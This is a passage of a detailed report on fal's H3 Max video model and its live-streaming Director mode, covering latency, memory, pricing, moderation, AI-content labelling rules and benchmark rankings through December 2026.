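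1. The viewer's browser opens a connection through WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a browser. Picture and sound arrive over it, and written directions go back the other way.
2. The browser sends an opening prompt of up to 50,000 characters, which describes the world of the story. The same message sets the resolution, the shape of the frame and, if the user wants one, a picture to start from. None of these settings can change until the session ends.
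3. Director generates the first segment. Segments last 10 seconds by default, and developers can choose any length from 5 to 15.
4. Director uses the last 39 frames of that segment as the starting point for the next one. It generates a short overlap again and drops it before sending the video, which hides the join.
5. When the user sends a new direction, a language model expands it with the earlier prompts in view. Director applies it to the next segment that it hasn't yet generated, and the server confirms that the direction has taken effect.

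If Director can't finish a segment in time, the picture freezes and the sound stops until the segment is ready. Ozuysal (2026), in *What is MiniMax H3 Max Director & How To Use It?*, describes the messages that warn a developer when this is about to happen.

Carrying over 39 frames preserves information about motion that is lost when each clip starts from only the last frame of the previous one. A single frame shows where a ball is, but not its direction or speed. UNREEL, an open-source streaming service with 14 films and eight live channels, uses the simpler single-frame method with H3 Max Turbo.

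### How long viewers wait for a change

According to Ozuysal, a 10-second segment adds only 8.5 seconds of new playback, so consecutive segments presumably overlap by 1.5 seconds. If Director starts generating each segment when the previous one begins to play, a direction that arrives just before generation starts would appear 8.5 seconds later. One that arrives just after would have to wait for the following segment, about 17 seconds in all. The average wait would be just under 13 seconds, plus the time needed to expand the prompt and send data over the network. On a channel where the audience votes, viewers also have to wait for the vote to close.

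Shorter segments make the video respond faster, but the overlap takes up a larger share of each one. fal hasn't published generation times for Director, so the table uses fal's times for the ordinary H3 Max endpoint at 768p. It also assumes a 1.5-second overlap for every segment length.

| Segment | New video | Denoising time | Time to spare | Wait for a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3.5 s | 2.46 s | 1.04 s | 3.5 to 7 s |
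| 10 s | 8.5 s | 7.55 s | 0.95 s | 8.5 to 17 s |
| 15 s | 13.5 s | 15.17 s | None | The stream falls behind |

At these speeds, Director would have only about a second to spare per segment, and expanding a prompt could use up all of it. Since fal allows 15-second segments, Director is probably faster than the ordinary endpoint, or its longest segments may be practical only at 480p.

### What Director remembers

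Director keeps only the last 39 frames of video, which is about 1.6 seconds at 24 frames a second. Its only record of anything earlier is the text of the prompts for previous segments. It keeps the last 12 prompts by default and up to 50 if the developer requests them.

Suppose a woman in a green coat leaves a kitchen, and the stream follows someone else for 20 seconds. When she returns, the prompts can still describe her as a woman in a green coat, but the model no longer has the frames that showed her face. The coat should still be green, but her face, the cut of the coat and the layout of the kitchen may change. If she had stayed in view, the model could have copied her appearance from the previous segment each time, though small errors could still build up from one copy to the next.

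fal says faces, clothing and places survive even a complete change of scene. Its product page shows a 30-second take in which one man stays the same while the world changes around him. The man is on screen throughout, however, so the example doesn't test what happens when a character leaves and comes back. fal hasn't published a test of that.

When fal launched its site, it said Director had up to two minutes of context. The two minutes probably refers to the prompt text, because 12 prompts for 10-second segments cover exactly 120 seconds. With the overlap between segments removed, 12 prompts cover about 100 seconds of finished video, and 50 prompts cover about seven minutes.

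Users can work around some of this. Ozuysal advises them to start the opening prompt's list of things that must stay the same, such as faces, clothes and furniture, with the word "preserve". A larger memory keeps a longer story consistent, but makes the stream change less sharply when a new direction arrives.

### Session limits and prices

"Endless" streams on Director have a time limit, which on September 8 was two minutes as standard and longer for customers whose plans fal had approved. By mid-November, fal had raised the standard limit to 15 minutes, and customers can still ask for more. A channel that runs all day on 15-minute sessions needs 96 of them. Each new session starts without the previous one's memory, so the developer has to include the story so far in a new opening prompt.

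The list price stayed at $0.08 per second of video, with a 60-second minimum charge of $4.80. A 35% discount lowered the rate to $0.052 until October 31, and a 30% discount made it $0.056 in the first half of November. The full price returned on November 16. At full price, a two-minute session costs $9.60, a 15-minute session costs $72, and a channel that runs around the clock costs $6,912 a day.

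An hour with one of video company Runway's talking digital characters costs about $12, compared with $288 for Director. Runway's products animate a prepared character, whereas Director can change the whole scene.

### Holding a character with reference files

fal also made a version of H3 Max that can keep a character the same across separate clips. Its reference-to-video endpoint was in early preview by August 31, and fal's *How To Use MiniMax H3 Max by fal* (2026), a guide last updated on September 1, lists it as available. A user supplies up to 12 pictures, video clips and sound recordings and refers to them in the prompt as "Image 1" or "Audio 1". In fal's example, one picture shows a pair of red basketball shoes and another shows a player, and the model puts the shoes on the player.

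This partly solves the problem of the woman in the green coat, because the model gets her picture again for every clip. Director's own settings allow only a starting picture, which it uses as the first frame of the session.

References make clips slower and more expensive. In the preview, fal reported a real-time factor of up to 1 at 768p, so a clip could take as long to generate as to play, which could leave no time to spare in a live stream. The price of each request includes 4,096 reference tokens, and further tokens cost $0.02 per thousand. One token covers 1,024 pixels of a picture, so four pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels add no charge. Video uses far more tokens, and a five-second reference clip adds $0.66 to the $0.40 price of a five-second 768p clip.

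### Moderating live prompts

fal can stop unwanted material before or after it generates the video. Director's server can reject a direction and give "content_policy" as the reason. On the clip endpoints, a safety checker examines the output and replaces anything it considers unsafe with a black frame. The checker is on by default, but the developer who calls the endpoint can turn it off. According to *When the Audience Writes the Script*, fal's documentation mentions checks for nudity and sexual content, and there is no apparent filter for copyrighted characters. MiniMax's own H3 service is stricter on paper, since it also screens for infringement.

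The early streams suggest that fal's checks did little to keep out characters from existing shows. MindStudio describes a viral "infinite Seinfeld" stream made with Director, in which the audience sent prompts about a stolen book of soup recipes. The model kept Jerry, Kramer and their diner recognizable from scene to scene. MindStudio doesn't say who ran the stream or whether they had permission.

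fal suggests on its product page that branded characters could greet viewers or explain products "with the right IP agreements in place". This seems to leave it to customers to get those agreements. The question matters more than usual for this model, because Hollywood studios were already suing MiniMax over its earlier video service.

Depicting real people raises similar problems, because anyone with a photograph of a face can upload it as a reference. The examples in fal's guide use AI-generated portraits, which avoids the issue. N3on's stream used his own face and voice.

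Checking a stream before it goes out is feasible because each clip is complete before it plays. *When the Audience Writes the Script* estimates that an outside moderation service takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to check a frame, while a five-second H3 Max clip leaves about 2.5 seconds free. Checking one frame per second would cost between $0.20 and $8 an hour, a small fraction of the cost of the video. The article proposes generating a harmless replacement for any clip that fails. That would take about another 2.5 seconds, and the stream would freeze unless it had a spare clip ready. Director has less spare time, so checks on its segments would be harder to fit in.

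Waiting for complaints is a poor way to moderate this kind of video. Twitch measures its moderation of live streams by whether it responds within 10 minutes of a report, and Director would show about 70 new segments in that time.

### Labels for AI video

The European Union's rules on labelling AI content took effect on August 2, 2026, less than four weeks before the first streams. *When the Audience Writes the Script* interprets them as requiring a machine-readable mark in the video and a visible label throughout a live broadcast. It estimates that a company could add both in a few weeks. Ozuysal's guide to Director covers each setting and message but doesn't mention a watermark or a label. The stream could still contain a hidden mark, but a developer who relied on the guide would have to learn about the visible label elsewhere.

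Viewers are more likely to need a label when a stream imitates the news than when the channel is called Infinite Slop. One developer built a round-the-clock AI news channel that turned news feeds and Reddit posts into video prompts. In Ozuysal's own test, the instruction to report "that something bad happened in England" was enough to make a newsreader start talking about the country. The newsreader was an anime character, so few people would have taken the report for real, but Director can also produce live-action scenes.

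The United States had no uniform federal rule requiring disclosure of AI video. A platform that generates video itself may not have the legal protection it gets for its users' posts. In China, Douyin, the country's version of TikTok, requires a live human behind every virtual host, and WeChat's video service treats streams by fully AI-generated hosts as violations.

### What critics and builders made of it

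Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, called fal's stream "pure slop" and predicted that nobody would really watch such a plotless mix of clips. But it took the speed seriously, because the stream proved that a model could make passable video faster than people watch it, and later models would presumably make better video. N3on's viewers also used the phrase "AI slop". He replies in NDTV Sports' *N3on "AI streamer" Controversy Explained As Kick Star Defends His Latest Move* (2026) that someone else would have done it if he hadn't.

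MindStudio provides some support for the quality complaint. It reports that in side-by-side comparisons, an accelerated copy of H3 running on a user's own machine looked slightly better than H3 Max. It doesn't say how many clips were compared or who judged them, so this is much weaker evidence than the leaderboard votes.

Enthusiasts cared more about what the audience could do with the clips than about how they looked. Pootlepress' *Have We Just Witnessed the Birth of the First Truly AI-Native Media* (2026) argues that earlier AI tools only produced new pictures, songs and films, while a show that responds to its viewers couldn't have existed before. Its examples include soap operas that never end and product placement that shows Coke to one viewer and Pepsi to another. Personalized product placement would be very expensive at fal's prices, because each viewer's version would need a separate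 stream at $288 an hour. WorkLife expects a more modest use, in which film directors try out camera movements and settings before a shoot.

Some of the first projects were games, where one person's choices matter and a session can be short. In ALIBI, the player questions suspects in a murder at a manor house. A horror game built on Director offers three choices at each turn and generates the chosen hallway after the player decides, so the player has to wait.

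Another developer removed the wait by generating the possible scenes before the player chose. With three options and five-second clips, each choice then costs $1.20 instead of $0.40, and two of the three clips go unused. Commenters on the project pointed out that preparing a whole game in advance would be much more expensive. Five choices in a row with three options each would require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 clips, which would cost about $145, and the player would see only five of them.

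Developers also had alternatives to Director. TanStack's *Live Generation*, a guide to an experimental programming toolkit, lists Director alongside FastH3 and three other live video models from another host, Reactor.

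## September to December 2026: H3 Max loses first place

By October 26, H3 Max had dropped to sixth place in image-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis, and the original H3 was first. These were the top eight models:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Possible rank | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original H3 (768p) | 1,140 ± 16 | 1 to 6 | $4.80 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 ± 15 | 1 to 6 | $2.55 |
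| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 ± 17 | 1 to 7 | $34.12 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 ± 17 | 1 to 7 | $9.12 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 ± 16 | 1 to 7 | $12.00 |
| 6 | H3 Max | 1,125 ± 17 | 1 to 7 | $5.76 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 ± 18 | 2 to 7 | $22.45 |
| 8 | FLUX 3 | 1,086 ± 16 | 8 | $17.40 |

Only 19 points separate the first seven models, which implies that people would prefer the first to the seventh just 53% of the time. The eighth model is 35 points below the seventh. H3 Max no longer has the highest score, but its possible ranks still include first, so it could still have been the best of the seven.

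H3 Max had also lost its price advantage. At launch, fal pointed out that it was the cheapest of the top 15 models on this leaderboard. By October, H3 and FLUX 3 Max were both cheaper and ranked higher.

H3 Max fell in rank only because five entries added after August 24, including the 768p version of H3, placed above it. Every model it had beaten in August that was still on the board remained below it, except H3 itself.

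### Why the rating fell by 76 points

H3 Max's rating fell from 1,201 to 1,125, mostly because the scale had changed. On August 24, Artificial Analysis fixed Seedance 1.5 Pro's rating at 1,000, and Kling 3.0 had a rating of 1,071. By October, it fixed Kling 3.0 at 1,000 instead. Subtracting 71 from the August ratings puts them on roughly the same scale as the October ratings.

| Model | August | August, minus 71 | October |
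|---|---|---|---|
| H3 Max | 1,201 | 1,130 | 1,125 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,192 | 1,121 | 1,121 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,110 | 1,039 | 1,067 |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | 1,106 | 1,035 | 1,061 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,085 | 1,014 | 1,028 |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,071 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On this scale, H3 Max lost five points, and its lead over Seedance 2.0 shrank from nine points to four. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

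H3 Max lost ground to mid-ranked models. Its lead over Grok Imagine Video 1.5 fell from 91 points to 58, which lowers its expected share of the votes between them from 63% to 58%. Seedance 2.0's lead over the same model also fell, from 82 points to 54, so the cause probably affected both leaders, not just H3 Max.

H3 Max may have lost first place because Artificial Analysis changed whose votes it counted. In August, Artificial Analysis said its rankings came from "blind user votes". By October, it was ranking models with sound using only votes from screened evaluators. It also seems to have thrown out many earlier votes, since the count for Seedance 2.0 fell from 15,202 to 2,799 and the count for Veo 3.1 fell from 8,462 to 3,499. H3 Max's count rose from 2,177 to 3,476, but Artificial Analysis may have thrown out some of its early votes too. If so, H3 Max's first place in August depended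 partly on votes that are no longer counted.

Some of the clips probably changed as well. The August entry for Seedance 2.0 was labelled 720p and cost $9.07 per minute, while the October entry had no resolution label and cost $22.45. Artificial Analysis may have tested the model again at a higher resolution, so even the comparison between H3 Max and Seedance 2.0 is only approximate.

### H3 against H3 Max at 768p

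In August, H3 Max was 16 points ahead of an H3 entry that was probably MiniMax's 2K service. In October, H3 was 15 points ahead of H3 Max with 768p clips.

Artificial Analysis gave no resolution for H3 Max in October, but it was probably 768p, as in August. H3 Max's 1080p setting only refines a finished 768p clip, and fal describes H3's 2K setting as an upscale too. Artificial Analysis excludes upscaled settings from its video editing tests. A similar policy here would explain why it listed H3 at 768p, and would keep H3 Max at 768p as well.

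Combining the margins of error of the two ratings, as for the August board, gives a margin of error of about 23 points for H3's lead. The lead could then be anywhere from −8 to 38 points, with about a 10% chance that H3 Max was the better model. The real margin of error is probably smaller, because both ratings are measured from Kling 3.0 and any error in Kling's position cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Based on the vote counts alone, the margin of error would be about 16 points, and the chance that H3 Max was better would be 3%.

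With the wider margin, H3 Max would win between 45% and 51% of votes against H3. A viewer might not notice the difference, but the result doesn't support fal's claim that H3 Max improves on H3, at least for image-to-video with sound. If anything, the retraining and acceleration together made the clips slightly less appealing, though that would be a small loss for such a large gain in speed.

The score difference between the two models changed by 31 points from August to October. Chance alone would produce a change that large only about 4% of the time, so the new voters or H3's different clips probably contributed. H3 Max's lead in August may therefore have come more from flaws in MiniMax's 2K clips than from fal's retraining.

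### Who was running H3

Artificial Analysis doesn't say which company hosted the H3 entry. Its price column doesn't show this either, because it always gives the price on the model creator's own service.

MiniMax's own service most likely hosted the H3 entry. Under the December version of its methodology, Artificial Analysis uses the creator's default number of denoising steps, or the default in the public code, and turns on prompt rewriting if the creator recommends it. MiniMax calls its prompt-rewriting system critical to quality, so the H3 entry probably used it. H3 Max has a different one, made by fal.

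The 15-point gap would then be between two complete services, each with its own prompt system. Good prompt rewriting by MiniMax could account for some of H3's lead, even if fal's network were just as good. But if Artificial Analysis had run the public files without MiniMax's prompt system, the result would look worse for fal, because H3 would have led without one of its main advantages.

The fairest test would run both models on the same machines with identical, already expanded prompts. fal is well placed to do this because it hosts both. Its own comparison used eight identical shots, six from text and two from a picture. That is enough to illustrate how the models differ, but confirming a 15-point lead would take around 2,000 direct votes.

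### How Artificial Analysis tests models now

The October ratings came from version 1.1 of the image-to-video benchmark. Artificial Analysis had replaced it with version 2.1 by November 23, so most of the results below come from a harder test than the one in which H3 Max came sixth.

The new version has 1,000 prompts for clips with sound and 500 for silent ones. Each prompt has its own starting picture. The company sorts the prompts by ten uses, such as advertising, film and social media, and ten capabilities, such as physics, camera control and lip sync. It draws evenly from all 100 combinations, such as an advertisement that has to show readable text, so the 1,000 prompts for clips with sound include about ten for each combination.

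The prompts are deliberately difficult, with large movements and several interacting subjects, because most leading models can already handle simple requests. A person checks each prompt before use, and the company retires prompts that no longer separate good models from bad ones.

Evaluators switch between two ten-second clips in a single full-size player. They see the starting picture beside the prompt, with short hints about what to look for. The company asks them to wear headphones.

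In the text-to-video test, about one in five comparisons is a hidden check with an answer most people agree on. If an evaluator fails these checks, the company discards every vote from that session. The company's description of the image-to-video test mentions screening but not these checks.

Artificial Analysis has also revised its statistical method. Its 95% intervals for text-to-video now include the uncertainty in every other model's rating, and it calculates each model's possible ranks by simulating the whole leaderboard. The October image-to-video board probably used the same method, since its margins were about twice as wide as those in August. The wider margins are more realistic, and they make it harder to establish a clear first place.

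### Which rules matter for a fast 768p model

Artificial Analysis shows clips at up to 1080p and never enlarges them beforehand, so a 768p clip may look softer than a 1080p one in the full-size player. This doesn't seem to affect ratings much, since the two highest-rated models in October were labelled 768p and 720p.

Clip length could matter more, because errors in a face or a movement have twice as long to build up in the benchmark's ten-second clips as in the five-second clips that fal advertises. Rivals that can generate 30 seconds at once get no credit for the extra length, which helps H3 Max.

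The difficult prompts could help or hurt H3 Max. fal trained it to follow prompts more closely, an advantage that would be easier to see when a request has several subjects and actions. But some ways of speeding up a model damage complex movement first, which would lower its score on a test full of running, collisions and crowds. Two of the ten capabilities concern sound and speech, so a model that had lost audio quality would also do worse.

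Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking for each capability once it has enough votes. The complex composition ranking, which covers counting, spatial relationships and the order of events, would be a better test of fal's claim about prompts than the overall rating.

Artificial Analysis doesn't state in its methodology which of fal's prompt-rewriting modes it uses. A slow mode could raise H3 Max's rating without penalty, because the rating doesn't account for generation time.

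Artificial Analysis measures models' speed only in its categories for silent video. H3 Max reached first place in a category with audio, so that ranking could not have shown that one model was both the best and the fastest.

### Whether H3 Max counts as "Modified"

Artificial Analysis can label an endpoint "Modified" when changes made for speed or cost affect the clips it produces. Under the December rules, warning signs include distillation, missing settings and noticeably worse clips, and Artificial Analysis decides each case itself.

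H3 Max doesn't appear to have had this label in October, when it was in the main ranking under its own name. The company may not have introduced the rule by then. The rule also might not apply to H3 Max, because it compares an endpoint with the model that the endpoint is supposed to run. fal presents H3 Max as a new model and calls itself the "original creator" in its press release, so the standard version of H3 Max is the one that fal serves. If fal had sold the same clips as ordinary H3, the retraining alone would have been a reason to label them.

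Artificial Analysis also lists at least two other versions of H3, Hyperflow H3 and Pika H3 Flex, as separate models. This is sensible when a company has really retrained a model and says so. But a host could also speed up a model in a way that damages the clips and avoid the label by renaming it, so the absence of a label is no evidence that fal's acceleration left the clips unharmed. Buyers still have some protection, because the renamed model is rated separately.

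### Other fast and retrained models

fal used the same approach on FLUX 3, a model from Black Forest Labs, and released FLUX 3 Max on October 19. A week later it was 52 points above FLUX 3 at less than a sixth of the price, a much clearer gain than H3 Max ever had over H3. Versions of H3 from other companies have done less well. On November 23, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* gave Video Rebirth's Hyperflow H3 a rating of 1,120, compared with 1,133 for H3, a gap within the error. Pika H3 Flex was 35 points behind H3 in text-to-video, at 1,124 against 1,159, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* two days later. That gap is too large to be a tie, but Pika charges less than half of MiniMax's price. These boards don't measure speed, so they can't show whether any of the three is as fast as H3 Max.

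FLUX 3 Max's result suggests that the approach can improve a model that starts with more weaknesses. H3 was already among the best video models, so fal had less to fix. But the two FLUX entries may have used different resolutions, so retraining might not account for all 52 points.

### New leaders in November and December

H3 stayed near the top for most of November. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (Sutter, 2026) reported that an open-weights model was among the top three on Artificial Analysis on November 13. This was almost certainly H3, which had a large lead over other open models. The two open-weights lists from later that month leave out H3 Max because fal hasn't released its weights, so its absence isn't evidence of its quality, good or bad.

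On November 24, the Chinese company Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds. Within a day, it had tied for first place in image-to-video on Artificial Analysis with a rating of 1,163, according to *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026). *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, puts MAGI-2 ahead of Seedance 2.5. A rating from the first day probably has a wide margin of error, as H3 Max's did in August.

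MAGI-2 was 30 points above H3's rating from the day before its launch, so it would be expected to win 54% of votes against H3. If H3 Max was still 15 points behind H3 on the new board, its rating would have been about 1,118, and it would be expected to win 44% of votes against MAGI-2. This is a projection from an older test with different prompts.

Sand.ai improved its model mainly by making it bigger. Its *MAGI-2* (2026) reports an increase from about 114 billion to 480 billion parameters and the use of three times as much training data as for the August preview. Only about 28 billion parameters are used for each token, which limits the computation per step. Sand.ai also used reinforcement learning to improve the picture and sound, but 智东西 reports that faults such as extra fingers had already become less common during the initial training. A host that retrains someone else's finished model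 can't make these changes to its size and initial training. The average rating across four Artificial Analysis boards rose from 998.5 to 1,150.3.

MAGI-2 also costs less than half of fal's regular price for 1080p video. Its price is 0.5 yuan per second, or a little over $4 per minute. Neither article gives MAGI-2's generation time, so H3 Max may still be much faster.

Newer models or the original H3 also led other rankings. On December 1, Arena ranked Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash first in image-to-video with 1,510 points and Kling 4.0 second with 1,498. H3 and Seedance 2.5 followed with 1,495 each. In China, H3 had topped SuperCLUE's image-to-video ranking on October 23 with 71.46 points, nearly five more than Wan 3.0, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技. SuperCLUE gives a model zero for any task it refuses or can't complete, which lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5 and Gemini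 Omni Flash 1.1. The 快科技 article doesn't mention H3 Max.
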